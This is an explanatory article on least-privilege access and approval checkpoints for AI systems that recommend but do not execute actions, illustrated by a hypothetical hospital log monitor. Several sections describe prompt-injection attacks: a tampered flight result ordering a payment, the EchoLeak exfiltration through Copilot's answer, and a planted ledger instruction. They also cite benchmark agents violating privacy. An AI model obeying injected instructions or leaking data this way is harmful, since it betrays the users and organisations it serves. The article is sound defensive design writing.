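# Least-Privilege Access and Escalation Checkpoints for AI Systems That Recommend but Do Not Execute Actions

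## What it means for an AI to recommend without executing

A recommend-only system is an AI that detects problems, ranks them or proposes actions, but lacks the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) needed to carry out what it proposes. A person or a separate program must authorise each action, and someone or something other than the AI then performs it. This arrangement suits work where an AI can spot trouble sooner than staff can, but a wrong action could do serious harm.

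A hypothetical hospital uses an AI to monitor its network logs. The AI flags a server as compromised, meaning that an intruder appears to control it, and recommends isolating the server from the network. Clinicians rely on the same server to view scans. Isolating it over a false alarm would cut off emergency doctors' access to X-rays and CT images with no security benefit. But if the alarm is true and the server stays connected, the intruder could keep copying patient records and move to other machines. The AI also lacks some of the facts relevant to this choice. For example, it cannot tell from network logs that a surgeon is using a scan in the middle of an operation.

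### Where advice sits on the scale of automation

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. At level 4 of that scale the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries the option out if a person approves. A recommend-only system stops at level 4. Four coarser grades are enough for the hospital:

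| Arrangement | Who decides to isolate the server | Who is able to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | An analyst who has read the logs | Network staff |
| AI advice (recommend-only) | A person, or written rules, on the AI's proposal | Network staff or a separate program, never the AI |
| AI action after approval | A person, on the AI's proposal | The AI |
| Independent action | The AI | The AI |

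An AI that only recommends actions and one that executes them after approval can look identical to the person on duty, because both show a proposal on a screen with a button beside it. But if the AI skips the approval step and tries to take a server offline, it succeeds if it holds the credentials, whereas the network equipment rejects the command from a recommend-only AI.

A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and argues that designers can automate each to a different degree. The hospital has automated almost all of the gathering and much of the analysis. It has also automated part of the decision, because the AI picks one response and recommends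 it. The action could be highly automated too, with a script that isolates the server within a second of a person's approval. The system would still be recommend-only, because the script runs under its own credentials and the AI cannot start it.

More recent scales for AI agents differ on whether they include this grade. Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a separate level where an agent may recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect, just below the level where an agent acts after approval. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise has a level for an AI that makes suggestions but executes no tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has no such level. It grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant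 and approver to observer. Even at the lowest grade, an agent can execute a step it has suggested once the user approves, so it already has the means to act.

Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency fits the hospital better than their ladder does. They use "autonomy" for how far an agent's designers let it run without the user, and "agency" for its capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on its tools. A program that runs all day unattended but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The hospital's monitor does too, because it reads logs overnight without supervision but cannot change any settings.

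A system's grade can also change. Shajari describes a trading agent that has permission to place live orders on the assumption that markets are normal. If a severe disruption undercuts that assumption, the operator's controls can restrict the agent to smaller positions, require human approval, or limit it to recommendations, even though the agent itself has not changed.

### The principles behind the design

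One justification for taking credentials away from an AI is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included it among eight design principles for computers that many people share. Security practice has since added that access should last only as long as the task requires. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens any investigation afterwards. If somebody wrongly isolates the imaging server, the hospital has to examine only the few accounts that were able to do it, and the AI's account is not among them.

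Least privilege is of little use if a request can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore also called for complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. They distrusted saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. So at the hospital, permission to isolate one server on Tuesday does not cover a second server, or the same server on Friday. The emergency route that engineers use when the normal workflow is down also needs a check.

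Separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both propose and authorise a sensitive action, comes from bookkeeping. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared, so stealing money takes two people. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson brought the rule into computer security. According to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, they argued that earlier research had served the defence establishment's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for data that nobody could improperly alter. Their proposal rested on separation of duties, "well-formed transactions" (changes made only through set procedures that keep the data consistent) and an audit trail.

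Saltzer and Schroeder described a closely related rule, which they called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, like that on a bank safe-deposit box, is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. In the hospital, the AI's proposal is one key and the approval is the other. Approval adds protection only if the approver can catch the AI's mistakes. A second copy of the same model, reading the same logs, is a poor approver because one misleading log entry can cause the same error in both.

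The 1975 paper also defines a "prescript", a term that never caught on, as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. A checkpoint is much the same, in that it is a point in the workflow that an action cannot pass without a recorded decision.

Fail-safe defaults, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, fits the hospital badly. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, and Saltzer and Schroeder considered a mistaken refusal safe because somebody will soon notice it. A user who cannot open a file will notice, but when a recommendation sits unanswered while an intruder copies records, the delay may go unnoticed and the harm continues. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and the poor fit here is a warning that someone has to choose, for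 each kind of action, what happens when nobody replies.

### How outsiders borrow a program's authority

A program can misuse access that it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user, who had no right to change the billing file, entered its name. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it allowed the write, and the billing data was lost.

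Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, with no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. Adding rules did not help much. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies one file and carries permission to write to it. The user would then have needed to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and the user did not have one.

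Prompt injection is the version of this problem that affects language models. An attacker places instructions for an AI in material it will read, such as a web page, an email or a log entry. This works because a language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel agent program that searches for flights and gets back a result with a tampered note field. The note contains an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker, and a program with access to the user's money may make the payment. Agents can't filter out all such text, because they often need to follow instructions they find while working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool's documentation also changes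 an agent's behaviour, as it is meant to. Harmful instructions differ from useful ones in where they came from and how far they shift the task.

If the hospital's AI has no credentials, an intruder who injects a sentence into a log cannot use the AI to isolate the server directly. The intruder can still cause a false recommendation, and if the isolation script executes whatever arrives in its queue, the script replaces the AI as the confused deputy. An injection that makes the AI treat the server as healthy is harder to stop, because the AI then makes no recommendation for a checkpoint to review.

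### Cannot act, told not to act, always obeyed

People describe three quite different arrangements with the phrase "the AI only makes recommendations".

In one arrangement, the AI cannot act because its account has no permission to isolate any machine. The hospital can confirm this by logging in as the AI, trying to isolate a test machine and checking that the command fails. The result does not depend on which model is running or what it has read.

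In another arrangement, the AI's account has administrator rights and its instructions are to ask first, but nothing outside the model prevents it from acting without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is weaker. Training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the probability varies with the input and the surrounding context. A guard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still misses 1 per cent, and attackers can search for those. Adding software outside the model to block unapproved commands makes this much safer, but the AI can still use the credentials if that software has a gap.

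The remaining arrangement satisfies every access rule but still leaves the decision to the AI. Suppose the hospital's AI has no permissions at all, and the night analyst approves every recommendation within a few seconds. The access logs show two parties, yet the AI has in effect decided each time. Access rights cannot prevent this, and experiments have found that people often accept bad advice from machines. The test is whether the analyst would have stopped a wrong recommendation, and a perfect approval record cannot establish that, because the AI may have been right every time.

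Verifying that an AI "cannot act" requires checking more than its own permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent may have no access to sensitive data and still have the authority to approve somebody else's access. Agents can also affect one another through shared resources, such as a recommendation queue that one writes to and another reads. If the queue's reader is itself an AI agent with administrator rights, Parisel's method counts that agent's powers as part of the first one's reach, provided the possible impact exceeds a threshold that the organisation sets. Parisel is measuring exposure here and does not claim that the first agent can command the second. The hospital still has good reason to ask who, or what, reads the queue.

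### The steps a recommendation must pass

TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* summarizes the design change as a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act". The path for the hospital's server has eight steps, and the AI takes part only in the first two.

1. **Reading:** the AI reads the logs its task requires, through an account that cannot change them.
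2. **Proposing:** the AI submits a recommendation record, which states the action, the target, the evidence, the AI's confidence, the expected effect, how to undo the action and when the proposal expires.
3. **Verifying:** a separate check compares the evidence with the original logs and confirms which services depend on the server.
4. **Applying the rules:** a policy gate, which is software outside the model, checks the proposal against written rules and answers allow, ask a person, or deny.
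5. **Escalating:** if the answer is to ask a person, the workflow sends the record to someone with enough authority, expertise and time to judge it.
6. **Reviewing:** that person, the reviewer, approves, changes or rejects the recommendation.
7. **Executing:** the executor, a person or program with credentials that the AI lacks, isolates the server exactly as authorised.
8. **Recording:** the workflow logs the action and its effect, including whether clinicians can still see their scans.

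## Limiting what the AI can read and reach

The hospital's AI cannot isolate a server, but it reads logs from machines across the network. Anyone who could steer it, or see everything it writes, would learn a lot about the hospital and perhaps about its patients, so its reading needs limits too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to set them: which tools the AI can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, what values the AI may pass to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much access a helper agent inherits.

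### Granting access step by step

The AI first needs its own account. If it used an analyst's login, it would have all of the analyst's access, and nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had run a search. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, recommends that operators log the AI under a separate identity from ordinary users and machines.

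The account then gets a read-only role, so the log store accepts its searches and rejects any command that would add, alter or delete an entry.

Within that role, the hospital limits which records and fields the AI can read. The AI needs times, machine names, addresses and data volumes to notice that the imaging server is sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. It does not need file names, which in a hospital may include patients' names. The log store should drop the file-name column before returning search results, because a name that reaches the model can turn up in anything the model writes.

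The AI proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. In Computer Weekly's *Navigating the AI access control minefield*, Jacob Connell of the security company Quorum Cyber points out that under older systems anyone holding a token could reuse it until it expired, sometimes for days, and nothing rechecked whether the holder should still have access. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time a token can be reused this way, but they are awkward for a monitor that runs all night, so the hospital uses two kinds of token. A scanning token covers the last day's logs and must be renewed every hour. When the AI raises an alert, a separate program issues an investigation token, which also covers older logs, but only for the machines in that alert, and expires after fifteen minutes.

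The next limit is a closed list of tools. The hospital's AI has three: one searches the logs, one looks up a machine in the inventory, and one submits a recommendation. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that they restrict which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised. With such a framework, the AI could use its permitted search tool on the wrong machine's logs, so the tool has to check every search against the token. The list also leaves out other AI agents. Parisel treats any link between two agents as running in both directions, because even a helper that only receives tasks sends back results, which can carry injected instructions.

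The hospital also blocks outbound connections. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adopts an existing rule of thumb that one session should never combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. The hospital's AI can't avoid the first two, since intruders can write text into logs and the logs describe staff and systems. So the firewall lets the AI's machine connect only to the log store, the inventory and the recommendation queue. This works only if the hospital runs the model itself. If an outside company hosts the model, every log entry it reads leaves the hospital, and CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with models hosted that way.

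Finally, the hospital needs a way to take access back. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent temporary access to a file and withdraws it when the subtask ends, for example when the tests pass. The paper compares PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse old access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them all. The trial was small, but it isolates the effect of revocation well. Revocation does not remove what the agent has already read, so to cut off the hospital's AI after a suspected injection, staff have to cancel its tokens and discard the session's working memory.

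### The hospital's permission set

Written out, the AI's permissions might look like this. The periods are illustrative.

| Resource | Access | Limit, or reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of network and login logs | Read | Times, machine names, addresses, account numbers and data volumes; one day for scanning, 30 days for machines in an open alert |
| Inventory of machines | Read | Name, purpose and responsible department |
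| Recommendation queue | Add a record | Fixed format; the AI cannot edit, delete or approve records |
| Patient records and scans | Refused | The size and destination of a transfer can reveal copying without the contents |
| Email and help-desk tickets | Refused | They hold private details, and outsiders can plant instructions in them |
| Firewall and switch settings | Refused, even to view | Settings files can contain passwords, and they show an intruder which routes are open |
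| Systems that issue tokens and record approvals | Refused | The AI could widen its own access or forge a decision |
| The internet and other AI agents | Refused | Either would give leaked data a way out |

Some of these refusals make the AI less accurate. An engineer may have opened a ticket on Monday saying that the imaging server will send a large backup to a new site that night. The AI can't read the ticket, so it will probably report the backup as theft. The hospital accepts some false alarms like this because a person can check the tickets in a minute, and because if the AI could read tickets, anyone able to file one could write to it directly.

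### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

The permission set gives the AI copies of the logs. Letting the AI collect them from the clinical network itself would require a standing account there and an opening in the firewall, and an intruder who took over the AI's machine could use both.

In a push-based design, a small program inside the clinical network sends new log entries to a separate store every minute or so, and the AI reads the store. The firewall rejects any connection that starts from the AI's side. For industrial networks, CISA recommends either this design or a brokered one, in which an intermediary passes data along, so that the AI never has persistent access to the network. Where the data must cross into a business network, CISA calls for one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps an audit record.

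When a protected network pushes data out over an ordinary connection, replies still come back in, and an attacker could use those replies to exploit a flaw in the sending program. The strictest version of push-based transfer uses a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the protected side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can return. The sender then gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to number the batches to let the receiving side spot a gap.

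The AI also can't fetch a field that the hospital didn't think to send, so someone inside has to change what the program sends. One-way transfer doesn't clean the data, so a sentence that an intruder injects into a log is sent out with everything else. An intruder who controls the sending program can also stop it, so the store should raise its own alarm when a batch fails to arrive.

### How read-only access does harm

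In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and documents to answer questions. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private material, and the instructions could lead it to put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The user's software would then contact the address automatically, as it does to display an image, which sent the data to the attacker. The user did not have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

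The data in this attack left through the assistant's answer, which required no permission to change a file, and a recommend-only system has to produce answers too. The hospital's firewall rule would not stop the same attack, because the connection would come from the analyst's computer, not the AI's. The page that displays recommendations therefore has to show the AI's text as plain text, with no images or working links.

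A "read" label can also be wrong. Opening some web addresses is enough to confirm a subscription or approve a request. Some message queues delete a message once a program has read it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the SELECT command normally retrieves data but can also call a function that changes records or disconnects another session. Even a read that changes nothing uses capacity. A fictional assessment in CISA's guidance, of an AI that predicts generator failures, requires data collection to stay below 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth.

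Product descriptions are no more reliable. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors to other services with the permissions their listed functions needed. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones included changing and deleting email. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional permission that allowed more than its listed functions needed. The hospital can guard against this by extending the test in which staff log in as the AI. On a test system, staff would run every operation the account allows and compare the data before and after.

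Broad read access creates another problem when several people share one AI. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet security company Cloudflare, describes an assistant that serves Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the assistant answers Bob's question from a document that only Alice can open, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own read access to give Bob information he may not see. Storing answers for reuse makes this worse, because Bob may receive one that the assistant prepared for Alice. The proposal cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which AI agents violated privacy in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases.

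One remedy is to attach access labels to each document and check them against the asker's permissions, before the text enters the model and again before the user sees the answer. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end. A cruder option is to restrict a shared assistant to what all its users may see, which makes it less useful. The hospital can mostly avoid the problem by showing the AI's recommendations only to security staff who may already read the logs. The problem returns if the hospital later lets ward managers ask the AI why a computer is offline.

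### Working out the smallest sufficient permissions

The hospital's list is short enough to write by hand. Writing one is harder for an AI that connects to Gmail, Slack and a dozen other services, because each service has its own set of overlapping permissions. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one permission. Picking the narrowest permission for each operation separately can give the AI two permissions when one would have covered both operations.

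MiniScope treats this as an optimisation problem. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform. Software outside the model looks up which permissions allow each one, and then chooses the cheapest set that covers the plan:

$$\min \sum_{v} \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every operation } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the agent gets permission $v$ and 0 otherwise, $C_i$ is the set of permissions that allow operation $i$, and the weight of a permission is the number of operations it unlocks. If the plan needs permissions that the user has not granted, the user has to approve them. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks each call before passing it on.

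Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications. For comparison, they also asked language models to choose the permissions. Commercial models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the smallest set 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and two open models did so 20 to 34 per cent of the time. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm something on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

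These trials measured permissions, speed and interruptions. The argument for MiniScope's security is based on its design rather than on these results. Its stated gap is that an attacker can still mislead the agent into performing a different operation under the same permission, or the same operation on a different target. In the hospital's case, the agent could be misled into searching the wrong machine's logs.

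Other evidence also suggests that letting the AI choose its own access is unwise. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes results from AuthBench, a test in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't need.

The smallest set of permissions for a task can also be ambiguous. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed tasks generated from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, about 30 per cent of tasks had two or more sufficient sets that could not be made any smaller, each allowing something that the others did not. On Google's services the figure was about 3 per cent.

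In one of Xu's examples, a program that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two permissions. One unlocks 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery. The other is read-only but unlocks 565 operations across 27 services. MiniScope's rule, which counts operations, favours the permission that can write. A recommend-only system has to use the read-only one and either accept that it exposes more data or put a filter in front of it. Whoever approves the permission should see both options. When Xu had six leading models choose from lists of sufficient permissions, 22 per cent of their choices were no better on any of four risk measures than another option on the list.

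Another approach predicts which permissions a task needs from its written description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it required out of a possible 15. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding a small language model trained to predict each task's needs raised this to 84.4 per cent, though that figure includes permissions removed by mistake. Of the 100 test tasks, 21 lost a permission they needed, and Noyan had decided beforehand that 10 per cent or more would be too many for a system that blocks access. The permission the model most often granted unnecessarily was database reading, which made up a quarter of all unneeded grants, so the method was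 weakest on a kind of access that a recommend-only system depends on.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that restricts what an agent may do after it has read something. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a program must obey central rules that it cannot change. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive that operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. SEAgent records the path that information takes between tools and checks it against the rules before every call. One rule stops an agent from sending email after reading highly sensitive personal data, and another stops it from making consequential changes after reading unvetted outside material.

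On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. This result depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. Ji and colleagues also wrote the rules for the types of attack they then tested. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, so an attack that no rule describes would get through.

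The effect on ordinary work was mixed. The share of correct tool calls fell from 79 to 71 per cent on tasks that needed two tools, but rose by four or five percentage points on tasks that needed one tool or at least three. In a second trial with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the share for two-tool tasks fell from 74 to 50 per cent. The average in that trial fell from 73 to 68 per cent, a loss that Ji and colleagues call modest.

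SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5 per cent of the tasks with three or more tools. In both blocked tasks, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the new label would allow attacks that the rule was meant to prevent.

### When nobody knows in advance what the AI must read

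All these methods depend on knowing the task in advance, but an investigation changes as it goes. The hospital's AI might start with the imaging server, find that the suspicious login came from a radiographer's laptop, and then need records from the remote-access system that the laptop used, which nobody could have listed when the alert first appeared. Restricting the AI to the imaging server's logs would stop the investigation at the laptop, but if it could read everything from the start, an attacker could exploit all of that access through an injected instruction.

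Parkinson and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but it might not allow the user's next request, such as fixing a fault in the code. Asking a person for permission each time doesn't solve this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

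Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small baseline of access that it can temporarily extend within a limit set by the owner. Each extension uses up a budget for as long as it lasts. Writing uses more of the budget than reading, and the rate rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. The multiplier is $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of those three properties that the session has already acquired, so the rate is 1.5 times the base rate with one property and 3 times with two. The system refuses any extension that would add the third. A property still counts after the extension ends, because the agent retains what it read. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they leave open whether agents that can see the rates would choose access that uses less of the budget.

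Silverlock is stricter. In Cloudflare's model, a person defines a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system combines the template with the requester's rights to set a limit on access that the task can never exceed. The task cannot use tools or reach network destinations outside that limit. The agent's credential expires with the task and works only with a secret key that the model never receives, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. Access can shrink while the task runs, and does so automatically when the agent reads protected data.

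Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a payment company's report against two internal ledgers each night. At the start, the agent can contact the payment company's support desk. Before the agent sees the report, the system removes that ability and waits until every control point has confirmed the change. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, and the system blocks it. The only output left is a fixed-format summary of statuses and totals for the finance team, with no free-text field where other data could be hidden. The proposal describes an architecture and gives no trial results. Cloudflare sells network controls of the kind it calls for.

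Under this model, the hospital's AI could not add the remote-access records to its current investigation. It would have to request a new task with its own ceiling and a fresh session. That protects against instructions injected into a log entry to make the AI ask for more, but it delays the investigation while an intruder may still be copying files. Parkinson and colleagues would let the AI read the records within the current task if the owner's boundary already included them.

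The hospital can choose based on the data involved. The AI has no outside channel, so extending an investigation from one machine's logs to another's adds fairly little risk, and the hospital can approve that in advance for fifteen minutes at a time. Access to patient records is riskier, so requiring a new task authorised by a person is worth the delay.

Somebody has to revise the access boundaries as experience accumulates. Silverlock suggests using the activity log to find permissions that no task uses and refusals that keep interrupting legitimate work, with a person deciding on each change. Both signals can mislead, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission unused for a year may be the one the AI needs in an emergency.

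## Turning a detection into a recommendation that can be checked

The hospital's AI can change nothing except the recommendation queue, so the record it adds there has to give the later steps something they can test. Suppose that one night it notices the imaging server, IMG-02, sending data to an unfamiliar address, and writes this:

> IMG-02 is behaving very suspiciously and has probably been compromised. It has sent large amounts of data outside the hospital. I am highly confident that it should be taken off the network as soon as possible. Disruption should be limited, and we can always reconnect it later.

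An analyst would understand the message, but a program could not apply a rule to it. "Taken off the network" could mean blocking all traffic, blocking only outside traffic or unplugging the machine. "Large amounts of data" doesn't point to any log entry. The message also has no time limit, so an analyst who finds it at noon can't tell whether it still applies.

### The fields of a recommendation record

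Here is the same alert as a recommendation record, with illustrative values.

| Field | Entry | Which later step uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `isolate_server` | The policy gate finds the rule for this action; the executor performs it and nothing else |
| Target | IMG-02, inventory number 4471 | The verifier confirms that the machine exists; the policy gate checks whether patient care depends on it |
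| Evidence | Log entries 88213 to 88219: 41 GB sent between 02:10 and 02:50 to an address that IMG-02 had not contacted in 30 days | The verifier looks up the entries; the reviewer reads them |
| Confidence | 0.85 | Escalation may use it, once the hospital has compared past values with outcomes |
| Expected effect | The transfer stops; radiology cannot open scans stored on IMG-02 | A dry run tests it; the reviewer weighs it; the final log compares it with what happened |
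| How to undo it | `restore_connection` on IMG-02 | The policy gate can treat reversible actions less strictly; the executor uses it if isolation goes wrong |
| Expiry | 03:25, half an hour after submission | The executor refuses the action after this time |

The AI must choose the action it recommends from a fixed list. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people treat as fact, argues that a confirmed request must have exactly one effect, and that a system should refuse an unsupported request instead of improvising a similar action. If the AI submits `quarantine_server`, which isn't on the hospital's list, the queue rejects the record.

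The record doesn't name an executor. The hospital chooses one, so the AI cannot route a command to a more powerful account than the job needs. CACAO, a security playbook format from the standards body OASIS Open, likewise separates the agent that executes a command from the target that receives it.

The recommendation would benefit from two more fields, evidence and premises. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) defines evidence as what an agent observed and premises as what must remain true for its action to stay justified. In the paper's example, an agent proposes a refund of 80 for a defective order when the limit is 100. If the limit then drops to 50, the order is still defective but the refund is no longer justified. A premise for IMG-02 would be that the server has no approved transfer under way. The executor can recheck this just before acting, which catches a change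 that happens well before the expiry time.

The other addition is a unique number that stops the same proposal from taking effect twice. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for validating AI-generated workflows, includes one in its proposals. It also tests separately whether a proposal is well formed and whether its result would break a rule. The hospital needs both tests, because the AI can fill in every field correctly and still recommend something harmful.

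### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose the AI's detector watches a hospital's 274 servers for a year, which is about 100,000 server-days, and 100 of those server-days involve a real compromise. The detector catches 95 per cent of the compromised server-days and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. This gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the alarms are correct.

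The calculation is easiest to extend as odds, meaning the number of true alarms for each false one:

$$\frac{100}{99{,}900} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \approx 0.095$$

The first fraction is the base rate, or how common compromises are before any alarm. The second is how much more often the detector flags a compromised server than a healthy one. Even a ratio of 95 cannot make up for a base rate this low.

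A second check that passes 90 per cent of true alarms and 5 per cent of false ones multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 0.90/0.05, or 18. About 63 per cent of the remaining alarms are then true, but the check also discards the alarms for nine or ten real compromises.

This result holds only if the two checks make independent errors, so that the second check still passes just 5 per cent of the detector's false alarms. If both tend to flag large backups as theft, the second check might pass half of the false alarms, and it would then multiply the odds by only 1.8.

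| Checks | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| With a second check, independent errors | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |
| With a second check, shared errors | 85.5 | 499.5 | 15% |

Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. The hospital's detector would need a rate below about 0.1 per cent for even half of its alarms to be right. CISA advises operators to compare expected false alarms with the base rate of true ones, because a false-alarm rate is of little use on its own.

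*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a simulation of a very large company's network. Rules that matched known-bad events found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1 per cent of attacks.

Canale also used a language model as a second check, which removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it checked but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. At those rates, 35 to 40 per cent of the hospital's remaining alarms would be real, but the check would have discarded 29 to 42 of the 95 real ones. Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, regardless of the model's output. In three simulated runs, the model then discarded none of the 25 attacks it still had to check, but it discarded four in three new runs.

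All these figures concern whether the alarm is right. Even if the server is compromised, isolating it may be the wrong response, for instance if blocking one outside address would stop the theft and keep the scans available.

### Tracing claims to the logs

The simplest way to verify a record is to look up what it cites. A separate program, with its own read-only account on the original logs, fetches entries 88213 to 88219, checks that they concern IMG-02 and adds up the volumes. This catches invented evidence, which can look plausible when a language model produces it.

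The program also needs a rule for cases it can't decide. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into valid, unknown, missing, expired and conflicting, and counts only valid evidence towards permission. If the log store is offline, a program using this scheme blocks the recommendation instead of letting it through unchecked.

Some claims need interpretation, such as a claim that a login is unusual for the account. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a two-stage check that an agent's operations worked. Fixed rules first confirm that the references are valid. A language model then answers "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown" and must cite the record. The hospital could use the same order, so that a model never judges a log entry that doesn't exist.

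*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested such checks on a simulated chemical plant where a language model proposes commands after equipment fails. Each command had to cite a trusted log of measurements and alarms, and the model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence. Other rules covered the hazard, the operating procedure and the model's authority to request the command. Without any AI, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With the smallest of the four models tested, it stopped in 13 when commands went through only a basic format check, and in 7 when these checks were added. The study ran each combination only once, so the exact numbers could change on a repeat.

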